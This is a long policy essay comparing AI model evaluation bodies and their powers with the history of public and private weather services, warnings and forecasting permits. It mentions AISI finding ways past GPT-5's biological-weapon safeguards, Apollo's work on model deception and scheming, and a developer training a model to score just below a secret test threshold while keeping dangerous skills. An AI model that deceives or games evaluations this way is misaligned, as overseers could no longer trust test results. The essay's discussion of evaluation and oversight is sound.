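# Public and private provision of AI risk assessment: what the history of weather forecasting shows

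## AI evaluation, weather services and what is being compared

An AI evaluation tests what an artificial intelligence model or system can do, how it behaves and what harm it could cause. The companies that develop the most advanced models test their own products. Government institutes, non-profit groups and commercial firms also run evaluations, and the word "evaluator" covers all of these bodies. Nobody has settled which of them should do which part of the work, who should pay for it, or whose judgement should count when a model looks dangerous.

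Weather forecasting has been through a long argument of the same kind. For about fifty years after Congress created it in 1890, the US Weather Bureau had the field nearly to itself. According to *Fair Weather* (2003), a National Research Council study of how government, business and universities divide American weather work, the only private meteorologists of any number before the Second World War worked for the major airlines. Commercial forecasting grew fast after the war, when air force and navy meteorologists came home. Disputes followed over what the state should give away and whether a public agency may offer services that a firm could sell, and they were still going on in 2003.

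### What happens in an AI evaluation

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested OpenAI's GPT-5 chatbot before its release in 2025. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, AISI found over a dozen vulnerabilities, each of which could have let someone use the chatbot's help to make a biological weapon. These were ways past the safeguards that should make the model refuse such requests, and OpenAI fixed all of them before release.

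The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* explains how such tests work. Staff start by identifying who might misuse the model, for what purpose, and at which step on the pathway to harm the model would help. Testing the harm itself would often be dangerous, so they look for a safer substitute task and then have to show that it is a fair one.

The cheapest technique is an automated set of questions. A language model grades the answers against a rubric written by experts, and staff compare its scores with human scores. To test models that act as agents, carrying out many steps on a computer by themselves, AISI set exercises in which the model had to find a "flag" hidden in a target computer system. In red teaming, experts tried to get dangerous help from a model. Uplift studies are the slowest technique, and measure whether people do better at a task with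 the AI system than with existing tools such as internet search.

Time before a release is short, so AISI planned its work in tiers. Automated tests would take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report. A worrying result would lead to another week or two of partly manual work, and a serious result would lead to several weeks of red teaming and perhaps an uplift study. AISI described this plan as an ideal and did not know how often a quick test would miss something that a more thorough one would catch.

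FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a recent example of an AI evaluation. In October 2026, Scale AI, an American company that builds tests, published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be put to good or bad use. Scale ran it on roughly 30 leading models. They generally answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67% correctly. More surprisingly, models answered most of the questions they identified as potentially dangerous, and they were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low.

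These evaluations do not certify that a system is safe, and the AI Security Institute thought the science was too young for an evaluator to give confident assurance of that. One reason is that a test shows only what the testers managed to get the model to do, and a determined user with more time, extra software or additional training of the model may get it to do more. The danger also depends partly on things outside the model, such as who wants to do harm and what else they would need.

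An audit is broader than an evaluation. Here it means a check of a developer's safety claims, systems and practices against a standard, using non-public information. AISI's testers asked what GPT-5 would do for a malicious user. An auditor would also want the company's internal test records, proof that the fixes reached the version customers use, and the name of whoever could have delayed the release. An audit can include evaluations, but a good evaluation result is weak evidence of how a company is run. The difference has some practical importance now because six companies have promised the White House that they will hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) describes the pledge as voluntary.

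### Who does the testing

These are the main outside evaluators in late 2026, with their money and their powers.

- AISI is a research organisation inside the UK's science department, and taxpayers fund it. It cannot impose decisions on companies or on the government.
- CAISSI, the US centre, belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. Congress gave it up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, and it tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers.
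- The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, and the EU budget pays for it. Since 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Act has let the Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.
- METR is a non-profit in Berkeley, California, known for testing whether models could replicate themselves without human help. It receives computing credits from the AI companies it works with and has no legal powers.
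- Apollo Research, a start-up in London, looks for deception and scheming, which means a model's covert pursuit of aims its developer did not intend. It has no legal powers either.
- Scale AI is an example of the commercial testers. It builds testing infrastructure for governments and companies, and its powers are whatever its contracts give it.

Of the bodies on this list, only the EU AI Office can legally require access to a model. In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, called for a UK regulator with that power, since AISI still relied on companies' cooperation (summarised in MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group*, 2026). The American arrangements are also voluntary. By May 2026 the centre had agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Hatheway, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*,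 2026). In August the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models, but it had not published the framework when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared. CAISSI leads only unclassified evaluations, and according to CEPA a separate classified process began in June.

AISI and CAISSI differ even more in budget than in powers. The British government promised AISI another £120 million (about $161 million) in the October 2026 budget, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is sixteen times the maximum CAISSI could receive for fiscal 2026, though the two sums may not cover the same length of time. The American figure comes from Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), which also covers a bill to authorise $20 million a year. The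 bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called that amount "insufficient". He proposed an amendment for $100 million but withdrew it.

The US centre has had three names in three years, and a reader of older documents will meet all of them. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the government announced in November 2023 at the British summit on AI safety, according to a wiki page, the EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. The department also changed its priorities, as SSTI, an American non-profit, reported: the centre would now be industry's main point of contact within the government for testing and joint research. The House bill of June 2026 would have kept the initials and changed the words, to Center for AI Security and Innovation. Then in September 2026 President Trump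 ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", an episode that Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, describes. The centre is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. (The British institute has changed its name only once, from "Safety" to "Security", in February 2025.)

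The changes of name matter less than what they show about the centre's legal position. The US Weather Bureau was also renamed, becoming the National Weather Service (NWS) in 1970, but its duties still come from an act that Congress passed in 1890. CAISI had no such law in June 2026, when the House Science Committee voted unanimously to advance a bill that would provide one. An administration can therefore redirect the centre easily. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that the centre's officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office.

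### The two fields side by side

No published work appears to compare weather services with AI evaluation at length, so critics have not yet had a chance to examine the comparison made here. The National Research Council committee thought the weather sector so unusual that lessons from other disciplines would be hard to apply to it, partly because its science is mature and people can rely on its forecasts every day. Applying lessons from weather services to AI evaluation deserves the same suspicion.

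Still, both kinds of work run from raw access through to a service for one customer, and the stages line up reasonably well.

| Weather work | Who does it in the US | AI evaluation | Who does it in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation: stations, balloons, radar and satellites measure the atmosphere | Mainly government; firms add some instruments | Access to the model | The developer grants it; in the EU the Commission can demand it |
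| Modelling: computers calculate how conditions will develop | Government, universities and firms | Test design, then running the tests | Developers, public institutes, non-profits and commercial testers |
| Forecast: what the weather will probably do | NWS and firms | Risk judgement: how likely and how serious the harm is | Developers, when they decide on release; outside evaluators advise |
| Official warning: a public alert with the authority of the state | NWS | Public alert about a dangerous model | No settled arrangement; AISI publishes some findings |
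| Tailored service: for example, a forecast for one farmer's crop spraying | Mainly firms | Assurance for a customer who wants to use a model | Commercial testers; CAISSI for some federal buyers |

The comparison is weakest in the row on modelling. A weather model starts from measured conditions and uses the laws of physics to predict a future state of the atmosphere, which can soon be checked against what happens. AI tests have no comparable equations. Somebody has to work out the pathway to harm before "this model answered 67% of the chemistry questions correctly" can support "this model makes a chemical attack more likely". The AI Security Institute admitted that it could not turn test results into risk assessments without such work.

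The row on warnings has no counterpart for AI. The law of 1890, which the National Research Council reprints, lists "the issue of storm warnings" among the government's duties. The list of tasks in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* includes standards, evaluations and the defence of American firms against burdensome foreign rules, but no duty to warn the public. The nearest thing to a warning so far came from AISI in London. When Anthropic held back its model Claude Mythos as too dangerous to release, AISI was the only body outside the United States with access to it. Within a week, CEPA recounts, the institute warned in a published evaluation that Mythos could hack into critical infrastructure that had previously been secure. People took notice because of AISI's reputation, but no statute set out what anyone should do next.

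Public bodies also provide some assurance for customers. According to NIST, CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for other federal agencies, to support evaluation at the point of purchase. This is tailored work for a particular client, although the client is also part of the government.

Two differences between the fields go deeper than any mismatch in the table.

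The atmosphere has no owner who can refuse access. A government can withhold its own station readings, but other countries can still launch satellites, and anyone can put up a thermometer. An unreleased AI model exists only on computers that its developer controls, so the developer can shut evaluators out, as can a government with influence over the developer. Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit a model to Britain's AISI for the second time within a month. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times citing the Telegraph, reports that the Trump administration had asked American developers not to share new models with AISI before release and withdrew the request in October.

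An AI developer may gain a great deal from a favorable evaluation, and may also supply the evaluator's access, computing credits or fee. Weather forecasters have had superiors and customers who wanted a particular answer, but the atmosphere itself has no stake in the forecast and does not fund the forecaster.

### Public goods, natural monopolies and hidden quality

Arguments about who should provide either service keep coming back to a few ideas from economics.

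A public good is something people can use whether or not they have paid, and without leaving less for others. A tornado warning is a standard example, because a household that hears it takes nothing away from its neighbours. AISI's published finding about Mythos was similar, since any hospital or power company could act on it without making it less useful to the others. Private firms tend to produce too little of a public good because most people who benefit never pay.

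The National Research Council classed weather information in general as a public good, but its reasoning is weaker than it looks. On whether outsiders can be kept from using the information, it appealed to the scientific norm that data should be open to anyone who pays the cost of a copy. But a company can still put a forecast behind a subscription. American weather data are open largely because federal law stops agencies from charging more than the cost of distribution, so their openness is partly Congress's choice.

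Unlike weather data, AI test questions can become less useful once they are public, because developers' models may learn them and high scores then mean little. Max Fenkell of Scale told FedScoop that the DualChem data stay out of circulation for this reason. An evaluator can give everyone its findings, and often its software (AISI gives away its testing framework, Inspect), but it may have to keep its best questions private.

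A natural monopoly is a market in which one producer can supply everybody more cheaply than two or more could, usually because starting up costs a lot and each further copy costs almost nothing. The National Weather Service's budget for collecting weather data was $88 million in fiscal 2003, excluding satellites, while distributing the data over the internet cost almost nothing. A second national network would double the large cost and add little. The National Research Council argued from European experience that even a private monopoly could not earn back the full cost of its instruments, and concluded that the government had to remain the main collector.

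Some AI testing also requires most of the work up front. Experts had to select DualChem's 600 questions and evaluators with doctorates had to review them, but Scale could then run the set on model after model. The case for a single provider is still weaker than in weather forecasting. Testing a model for hacking skill and testing it for deception require different people, and the AI Security Institute saw great value in having several groups work on the problem from different angles. Where one body does have a natural advantage, it is often because of secrecy. A state evaluator can use intelligence about real threats that private testers are not allowed to see.

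In both fields, a firm can sell a tailored product to some customers and exclude everybody else, as with a spraying forecast sold to one farmer or a group of farmers. This leaves room for profit and competition. The National Research Council still wanted a case-by-case judgement on whether such work belongs to business, since a commercial price may shut out people who need the service.

Economists call a product a credence good when customers cannot judge its quality even after using it. A firm that buys a forecast of a 20% chance of a severe hailstorm this season learns almost nothing about the forecaster's skill from whether the storm comes. Daily forecasts avoid this problem because they can be checked against the weather every day, so a poor forecaster soon has a poor record. There is no such check on an AI evaluator's report that a model gives no useful help with a biological weapon.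 If no attack follows, the model may have been harmless, or the test may have been weak and nobody attempted an attack. A buyer who cannot tell which is true has reason to choose the cheaper evaluator, while a developer has reason to choose a more lenient one.

Public goods and natural monopolies are reasons for the state to pay for shared data and tools, but hidden quality is a reason for somebody to check the sellers. The state could do that checking without running any tests itself.

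### Three ways to divide the work

One position is that a public body should make the authoritative assessment of dangerous AI systems and alone issue official warnings about them, as a national weather service does for storms. A second is that the public body should produce basic tests, tools and findings for everyone and leave tailored services to private firms, which is roughly how the Weather Bureau and the new private forecasters tried to divide the work in 1948. A third is that private auditors should examine the developers, while the state sets the standards and supervises the auditors.

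## The case for a public assessor that alone issues official warnings

When the Japan Meteorological Agency (JMA) warns of a flood, it must immediately notify the police, the fire authorities, the prefectures and the national broadcaster. The broadcaster must air the warning at once, and mayors must try to get it to everyone in their area. A private forecaster with a permit may tell customers to expect the same flood, but issuing a warning is an offence punishable by a fine of up to 500,000 yen. These rules come from the *Meteorological Service Act* (1952), which Japanese Law Translation publishes in English as amended in 2025. They clearly put into law the view that the state should keep the gravest judgements for itself.

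### What the argument rests on

An official warning differs from a forecast mainly in what people do in response. GFDRR's *Power of Partnership*, a World Bank guide to public and private weather services, treats official warnings as a separate stage of the work because they can lead to evacuations. If two bodies issued conflicting warnings, a mayor would have to choose which to believe before deciding whether to move anyone, and residents who had heard both might stay at home. South Africa's parliament gave this reason in 2001, when it allowed only the national weather service to issue severe-weather warnings so that there would be a "single authoritative voice". Tanzania's parliament used the same phrase in 2019. The reasoning is plausible, but the wording of a statute is not evidence of how often people fail to act when alerts conflict.

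Making one public body responsible also makes it clear who is at fault when a flood comes without warning. Under the Japanese act, the JMA *must* give suitable warnings, while a private firm may keep quiet if an alarm would upset its customers. However, according to WMO's *Revised Guidelines for Public-Private Engagement* (2024), some national laws exempt the weather service and its staff from paying damages when a forecast or warning turns out wrong. The exemption is meant to protect forecasters' professional freedom, since they might warn too rarely if they feared a lawsuit after every false alarm. Such a service therefore answers to ministers, parliament and the press more than to a court.

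The other two reasons are stronger for AI than for weather. One is secrecy. Developers often give the American testing centre, still called CAISI when NIST (2026) described the practice in May, versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, so that evaluators can examine dangerous abilities thoroughly. Its agreements with developers also allow testing in classified environments. Sharing a powerful model without safeguards is dangerous, so a developer has good reason to want few recipients.

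The last reason is compulsion. JMA staff may enter private land to take observations, and anyone who refuses them entry risks a fine of up to 300,000 yen. The state pays for any loss the visit causes. A weather service seldom depends on this power, because it can usually put the instrument in the next field. An evaluator of an unreleased model has no next field, and only a state can order the developer to grant access. (A parliament could also order developers to admit a private auditor, so this is an argument for state power and only indirectly for a state evaluator.)

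### How Japan's permit system works

The Japanese act defines a forecast as the announcement of a prediction based on observations, and a warning as "a forecast which is made to warn that a serious disaster may occur". A warning can therefore have the same content as another forecast and differ only in its purpose.

Anyone other than the JMA who wants to run a forecasting service needs a permit from the agency's director-general. Each permit fixes the purpose and scope of the service. The main conditions are these:

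- The applicant needs enough staff and equipment to collect and analyse the data.
- The applicant must be able to receive the JMA's warnings quickly, and once in business must try to pass them on to customers.
- Every office that predicts the weather must have a certified forecaster, who has passed a state examination, and that person must make the predictions.
- Anyone predicting earthquake shaking, volcanic activity or tsunamis must use methods that meet the ministry's technical standards.

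The JMA must grant a permit to any applicant who meets the conditions, with a few exceptions, such as those who made a false statement in the application or were fined under the act in the past two years. It may attach further conditions only as far as the public interest requires. These limits matter because the JMA also prepares specialised forecasts to order for a fee, and could otherwise use the permits to keep out rivals.

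Private predictions of floods, landslides, storm surges, tsunamis and volcanic eruptions form a middle tier between ordinary forecasts and warnings. A firm may supply them only after explaining to the recipients what to watch for when using them, and it must take steps to stop the predictions from reaching anybody else. The idea seems to be that a factory manager who has had the explanation will not mistake a private flood forecast for an order to evacuate, while a stranger who sees it on social media might.

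Private forecasting has grown under these rules. WMO's *Public-Private Engagement in Japan Underpinned by its Legislative Framework*, an article expressing its author's personal views, reports 81 permit holders in June 2020, including the defence ministry, a university and some individuals. More than 10,000 people held the forecaster's certificate. By then, private firms had been forecasting for the general public for about 25 years and for particular clients for much longer. In 2001 the JMA's legal mandate changed accordingly, from mainly providing weather services itself to ensuring "the sound development of meteorological services" by all providers.

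The latest amendment, in force since 29 May 2026, deals with forecasters the JMA has trouble reaching. *Weather Forecast Data for Business in Japan* (2026), a guide by the Japan Weather Association, which itself sells forecasts under a permit, summarises the change. Foreign companies already needed a permit to forecast Japan's weather for users in Japan, and they must now designate a representative in the country before they can get one. The JMA may publish the names of unlicensed providers. The amended act also allows it to revoke the permit of a holder it cannot find, thirty days after a public notice.

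Publicity is probably a stronger penalty than the fine for working without a permit. The maximum fine is 500,000 yen, which would matter little to a global app company even if Japan could collect it. The EU had the same difficulty with AI developers abroad and chose a similar remedy. Its AI Act generally requires a developer outside the Union to appoint a representative there before putting a general-purpose model on the market.

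### How common exclusive warning rights are

International law does not require countries to have a weather law, but some 69 have adopted one, 25 of them since 2010. These figures come from *Weather, Law, and Public-Private Engagement*, a GFDRR study that Hodgson (2024) wrote for the World Bank. The World Bank says such laws usually give the national weather service the exclusive right to issue warnings.

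An older survey, WMO's *Responsibility of NMHSs in Issuing Meteorological Information*, gives nearly the opposite impression. It summarises the legal position of 64 national weather services in about 2005. The most common entry by far is that no express provision gave the service exclusive rights over forecasts or warnings. More than a dozen countries had no law establishing a weather service. India's service had operated under an executive order since 1875, and the American AI testing centre has a similar legal footing.

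The two surveys are compatible because Hodgson studied countries that had passed weather laws, while the WMO also counted those that had not. Many of the laws are also newer than the WMO's survey. Indonesia reserved early warnings to its agency in 2009, Vanuatu to its director of meteorology in 2016 and Tanzania to its weather authority in 2019. Exclusive rights have probably become more common since 2005. A database of national weather laws that the WMO (2025) launched last December may eventually show by how much, but some members have yet to confirm their entries.

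Countries differ much more on ordinary forecasts than on warnings. The table draws on the Japanese act and on the WMO's survey and guidelines, and its Chinese and American rows describe the law as of about 2005.

| Country | Severe-weather warnings to the public | Ordinary forecasts to the public |
|---|---|---|
| China | Only the state weather service | Only the state weather service |
| Tanzania | Only the state weather authority | Others need the authority's permission |
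| Japan | Only the JMA, with exceptions by cabinet order | Others need a permit, which the JMA must grant if they qualify |
| Germany | The state service has a duty to issue official warnings but no express exclusive right | No express exclusive right |
| United Kingdom | No exclusive right, but emergency services must take the Met Office's warning arrangements into account | No exclusive right |
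| United States | The survey lists no exclusive right | The weather service's parent agency generally may not restrict how people use or resell its public information |

Many governments have not decided the matter. In a 2018 survey, 58% of the WMO's members replied. Of these, 34% had no rule on whether outsiders' observations and forecasts were forbidden, unrestricted or allowed under conditions, and a quarter had no law or formal regulation on the roles of the public and private sectors.

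This record partly supports the defenders of exclusive warnings. Legislatures in countries as different as Japan, South Africa and Vanuatu have adopted the rule. But Britain and Germany run respected warning systems without it, so the rule can hardly be necessary.

### The American and European counterparts in AI

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury, War and Homeland Security departments 60 days to set up two things.

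The first was a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at advanced cyber work, such as breaking into computer systems. The departments also had to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's signals-intelligence and code-breaking service, decides whether a model has crossed it, and must consult other officials but does not need their agreement.

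The second was a voluntary framework under which developers can ask the government whether a model is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". These partners get the model early to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. The order rules out any reading that would create a mandatory licence for new models.

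This is only partly voluntary. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that developers could not opt out of the NSA's oversight, and the order does not make the benchmarking depend on their consent. But the order grants no power to obtain an unreleased model from a developer that refuses. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline, if the definition of a covered model is narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks.

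The administration has stronger tools outside the framework. In June it put Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models under export controls, which effectively took them off the market until the company had improved their security (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Developers presumably consider this when deciding whether to volunteer for an NSA review.

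On paper, the European Commission can compel developers to let it evaluate their general-purpose AI models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce Article 92 of the AI Act, which allows an evaluation on two grounds. The Commission may check whether a developer is complying with the act when the documents it has requested do not settle the matter. It may also investigate systemic risks, meaning harms that the most capable models could cause across the EU, and an alert from a panel of independent scientists can prompt such an investigation. It can request the source code and access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, and can fine a developer who refuses. It may also appoint outside experts, who must be independent of AI developers, to carry out an evaluation on its behalf.

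So the Commission holds the authority but need not do the testing. The American order leaves the benchmarking with government departments.

### Where the position is weakest

#### A monopoly without money

An exclusive right to issue warnings does little good if the body that holds it cannot detect storms. National weather services in many low- and middle-income countries are short of money, which limits their ability to collect even basic observations, according to PreventionWeb's summary of the World Bank study. In such a country, an exclusive right can leave a poorly equipped service as the only lawful source of warnings and force a better-equipped firm or university to stay silent.

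A defender of exclusive rights can reply that inadequate funding is to blame. PreventionWeb's *The power of partnership* lists the World Bank's advice, which is to fund the public service properly for whatever role the government gives it, keep severe-weather warnings consistent and consider only minimal regulation of the private market. The reply is fair, but governments control both the law and the budget, and passing a law costs less than funding a service. The Congressional Research Service notes that Executive Order 14409 relies on existing appropriations and leaves unclear what resources the benchmarking will have.

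A better reply comes from the Japanese act, which lets the JMA delegate observations to companies, local governments and individuals, and ask others who run weather stations to report their results. An agency that alone issues warnings can therefore use evidence from many sources. An AI agency with too few staff could likewise use tests by METR or a university and still make the final decision itself.

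#### Errors that nobody may contradict

Tanzania's law goes further than banning rival warnings. Nobody may give the public a forecast without the authority's permission. A meteorologist who thinks the authority has missed a cyclone must ask it for permission to say so publicly. A minister can also pressure a single office more easily than several.

Under Indonesia's law, only the state agency may issue early warnings, but observers on ships, aircraft and oil platforms who see an extreme event must tell others immediately and report it to the agency. This exception is useful because the people closest to the danger can alert others without waiting for permission.

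Under the American arrangement for AI, few people could recognise an error. A memo by Mingyan Liu, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), points out that the NSA helps to set the standard and its director then decides which models meet it, with no outside check. The fuller version, in the Federation's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026), describes mistakes in both directions. If the director labels a harmless model as covered, its developer loses time and the government wastes effort. If the director fails to label a dangerous model, it can reach the public without the safeguards it needs. Developers cannot examine the tests or check that the NSA treats every company alike, and Liu thinks some may stay away for that reason. If they do, a voluntary scheme would miss models it was meant to catch.

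Under Liu's proposal, the NSA would still make the final decision. Federally funded research centres that already do classified work, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, would run the tests. For each standard, they would report that the model exceeds the threshold, that it does not, or that the result is undetermined. The last category seems especially valuable, because a director who receives only a yes or a no cannot tell how uncertain the result is. Liu suggests budgeting $30–75 million for the first year and $20–50 million a year after that. The centres would be independent of the developers but much less independent of the Defense Department, which pays them.

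This proposal also weakens the argument from secrecy. The government can clear outsiders to see secret evidence, so people outside the deciding agency can still check an assessment, though secrecy limits how many can.

#### Criteria that outsiders cannot see

Japan has a higher grade of alert, the emergency warning, for likely catastrophes. Before the JMA sets the criteria for one, such as an amount of rainfall, it must consult the prefectural governors, who must consult the mayors. It must then publish the criteria without delay. The same applies when it changes them. A mayor who receives an emergency warning can therefore know what it means, and may have had a say in the criteria.

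The NSA's threshold is classified. Defenders of the secrecy make a good argument that AI developers, unlike the weather, can respond to published criteria. A developer who knew the threshold could train a model to score just below it on the tests while keeping most of its dangerous skills. Publishing the threshold would also show hostile governments which skills American intelligence fears most.

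That justifies hiding the test questions and perhaps the exact threshold, but it is a much weaker reason to hide the rest. The order classifies the benchmarking but does not require secrecy for the voluntary framework, which covers how developers come forward and what happens to the models they hand over. The White House nevertheless declined in August to disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules", and Forlini could not determine whether the motive was national security or a wish to avoid outside comment. By early September federal agencies faced a lawsuit (Hale 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*).

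The NSA's deputy director said in August that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, but did not even name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). A hospital choosing between two AI products therefore cannot find out whether the NSA has looked at either.

The government could keep its test questions secret and still publish the kinds of capability it tests for, the steps in a review and how to challenge a decision. Liu similarly wants NIST to take public comments and then publish criteria for choosing the trusted partners. The order sets no such criteria, although early access to the strongest models is a commercial advantage.

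### Warnings and assessments are different monopolies

Most of these objections are to a monopoly on assessment, and a country can have a monopoly on warnings without one, as Japan does. Each of the 81 permit holders could disagree with the JMA about how much rain would fall, and customers of a firm that forecast the rain correctly could prepare even if the agency missed the flood. Outsiders can also compare the firms' forecasts with the agency's.

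The American order has almost the reverse arrangement. The NSA's director alone decides whether a model is "covered", but the order creates no duty to tell the public. The agencies may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Early access gives the trusted partners a kind of private warning and time to repair their systems, while everyone else has to wait for someone to publish.

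The director's monopoly is at least narrow, since it covers only one label for one kind of danger. Neither the order nor the EU's AI Act stops METR, Britain's AI Security Institute or a university from testing the same model and publishing the results.

A government that went further and copied Japan's ban on unofficial warnings would find it much harder to draft for AI. In weather, a firm can state how much rain it expects and leave the warning to the agency. But the statement "this model can break into power stations" is both an assessment and a warning, and the British institute's published findings on Claude Mythos served as both. A law that reserved warnings about AI models to one agency would either be too vague for evaluators to tell what it allowed or stop them from disclosing the findings that matter most. If the agency then made a mistake, nobody else could lawfully correct it in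 public.

A milder rule would let anyone issue warnings but attach official consequences only to the state's, which would keep most of the benefit. British law comes close to this for weather. Anyone may predict a storm, but the emergency services must take account of the Met Office's arrangements for warning the public, so a county with two conflicting alerts knows which one it must legally consider. The public may still hear both and be confused. That is probably acceptable for AI, because the first people who need to act on a warning about a model are security staff at hospitals, banks and software companies, who can weigh two reports, unlike a family with ten minutes to leave the house.

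Such a rule would need to list who must do what when a warning is issued. Japan's act assigns these duties, from the police down to the mayors. Executive Order 14409 has only the start of such a list. It provides for a clearinghouse where the Treasury and other agencies are to confirm software vulnerabilities and coordinate how patches are distributed. Participation is voluntary for AI companies and infrastructure operators, and the order does not require any of them to install a patch.

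## The case for an open public core with private services built on it

A state can also support AI evaluation without ruling on any model, by paying for the expensive inputs that many evaluators need, publishing them, and leaving firms to sell services tailored to particular customers. Most of the argument for this approach concerns the effects of charging for something that costs nothing to copy.

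### An example with prices

Suppose a suite of AI tests costs $2 million to build and nothing to copy. Ten large users value it at $300,000 each, and twenty small ones, perhaps university groups and start-ups, at $50,000 each. A firm that charges $200,000 sells ten copies and just covers its cost. The twenty small users go without a suite worth $1 million to them in total, although supplying them would cost nothing.

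| Price per copy | Users who get the suite | Revenue | Value to users minus the $2 million cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | 10 | $3 million | $1 million |
| $200,000 | 10 | $2 million | $1 million |
| $50,000 | 30 | $1.5 million | $2 million |
| Free | 30 | Nothing | $2 million |

No single price covers the cost and is low enough for every user. The firm could charge each group a different price, as software companies do when they discount for universities. At $150,000 for large users and $50,000 for small ones, it would take in $2.5 million and shut nobody out. But it would have to tell the groups apart and stop small users from passing copies to large ones, which is awkward in a field where evaluators need to check one another's tests. Competition does not help much either, because a rival would spend another $2 million on a similar suite, and the two firms would then undercut each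 other until the price approached zero, the cost of a copy.

With slightly different numbers, nobody would build the suite. If the ten large users valued it at only $150,000 each, no single price could raise more than $1.5 million, even though the suite would be worth $2.5 million to the thirty users together.

The taxes that fund free provision discourage some work and investment. In the original example, free provision remains the better option only if raising each tax dollar does less than 50 cents of such harm. It also gives the ten large users $3 million of value at other people's expense. A government that objects to this could recover the money through a levy on large AI developers, whether or not they use the suite. The harder problem is knowing what to build, because a ministry that gives a suite away has little evidence of its value except download counts, whereas ten buyers paying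 $200,000 each would prove that it was worth its cost.

The National Research Council made much the same case for weather in *Fair Weather*. The report defines "core products" as the checked, widely useful outputs of a public information system, including models, forecasts and warnings. A firm could hardly recover the cost of these without restricting reuse and resale, which would make it harder for others to improve them. Tailored products leave room for several firms because customers need different information. A ski resort operator wants to know about snow on its own slopes, and a power plant operator wants hourly updates on where a hurricane will come ashore.

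As evidence, the Council pointed to Europe, where weather data was expensive and the industry adding value to it was fairly small. This is suggestive, but European and American markets differ in many other ways.

### How the United States divided the work

American private forecasters first had to get access to the Weather Bureau's data. *Weather Is the Nation's Business* (Advisory Committee on Weather Services, 1953) reports that in 1940 a government-appointed committee recommended that the Bureau control the release of its teletype reports, which carried observations across the country. Private meteorologists got access only in 1946, under agreements that the Bureau could revoke.

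By then the Bureau's long dominance was ending. The armed forces had trained so many meteorologists during the war that the country went from having hundreds to having thousands. Most went back to their original fields, but some joined the Bureau and others became private forecasters.

In Circular Letter 22-48, sent to all stations on 9 March 1948, the Bureau told staff to concentrate on observations, warnings, forecasts for the general public and research for the general good. They could advise a whole industry, such as agriculture or shipping, but they were not to give one business a regular daily service that took special study or lengthy interviews. When in doubt, they were to consider whether a similar request in another profession would go to a private engineer or lawyer. In an emergency, they could give anyone whatever information safety required.

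On 30 and 31 March the Bureau's chief met consulting forecasters and the American Meteorological Society in Washington. They agreed on a Six-Point Program that went further, in effect committing the Bureau to help its new competitors find customers. The Bureau would tell the organisations it served that they were not getting an individual service, and give them a list of consulting firms. Its staff would look out for businesses that could use a consultant. It would accept outside grants for research and statistical surveys only when private consultants could not do the work.

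*Fair Weather* gives two accounts of whether the conference or the Bureau's letter came first. In the opening chapter, the National Research Council implies that the conference did, because it describes the conference and then reports that the Bureau issued the letter "instead" of adopting the program. Pielke (2003), in *Public-Private Provision of Weather and Climate Services*, an appendix to the same study, puts the letter two weeks before the conference. The dates on the documents show that the letter came first, by three weeks. Pielke suspects that the Bureau wanted to get ahead of the agreement. That may be right, though the Bureau presented the letter as a summary of rules already in force.

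The Bureau already had a policy, set out in the letter, when its chief agreed to the more generous six points. It never sent the six points to its field offices, which kept working from the letter. This order matters in judging the Bureau, because it shows that the Bureau did not sign an agreement and then replace it with a weaker text.

In 1953 the Commerce Department appointed eight meteorologists to review the Bureau. Six worked in the private sector, for two airlines, an instrument maker, a gas and electric company, an association of crop-hail insurers and a weather consultancy. The other two came from the American Meteorological Society and the University of Minnesota. The committee largely sided with business, but only one member came from a consultancy, and most of the others worked for organisations that used weather information.

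The Advisory Committee on Weather Services compared the Bureau with the public health service, which deals with epidemics and leaves individual illnesses to private doctors. It found that some Bureau offices competed with private forecasters and tried to win over their clients. Officials also stretched the term "industry-wide" to cover services the committee thought they should not provide. The committee wanted the Bureau to cancel the circular letter, issue an amended version of the six points and stop licensing access to the teletype, which it thought should be open to any taxpayer who paid for the equipment.

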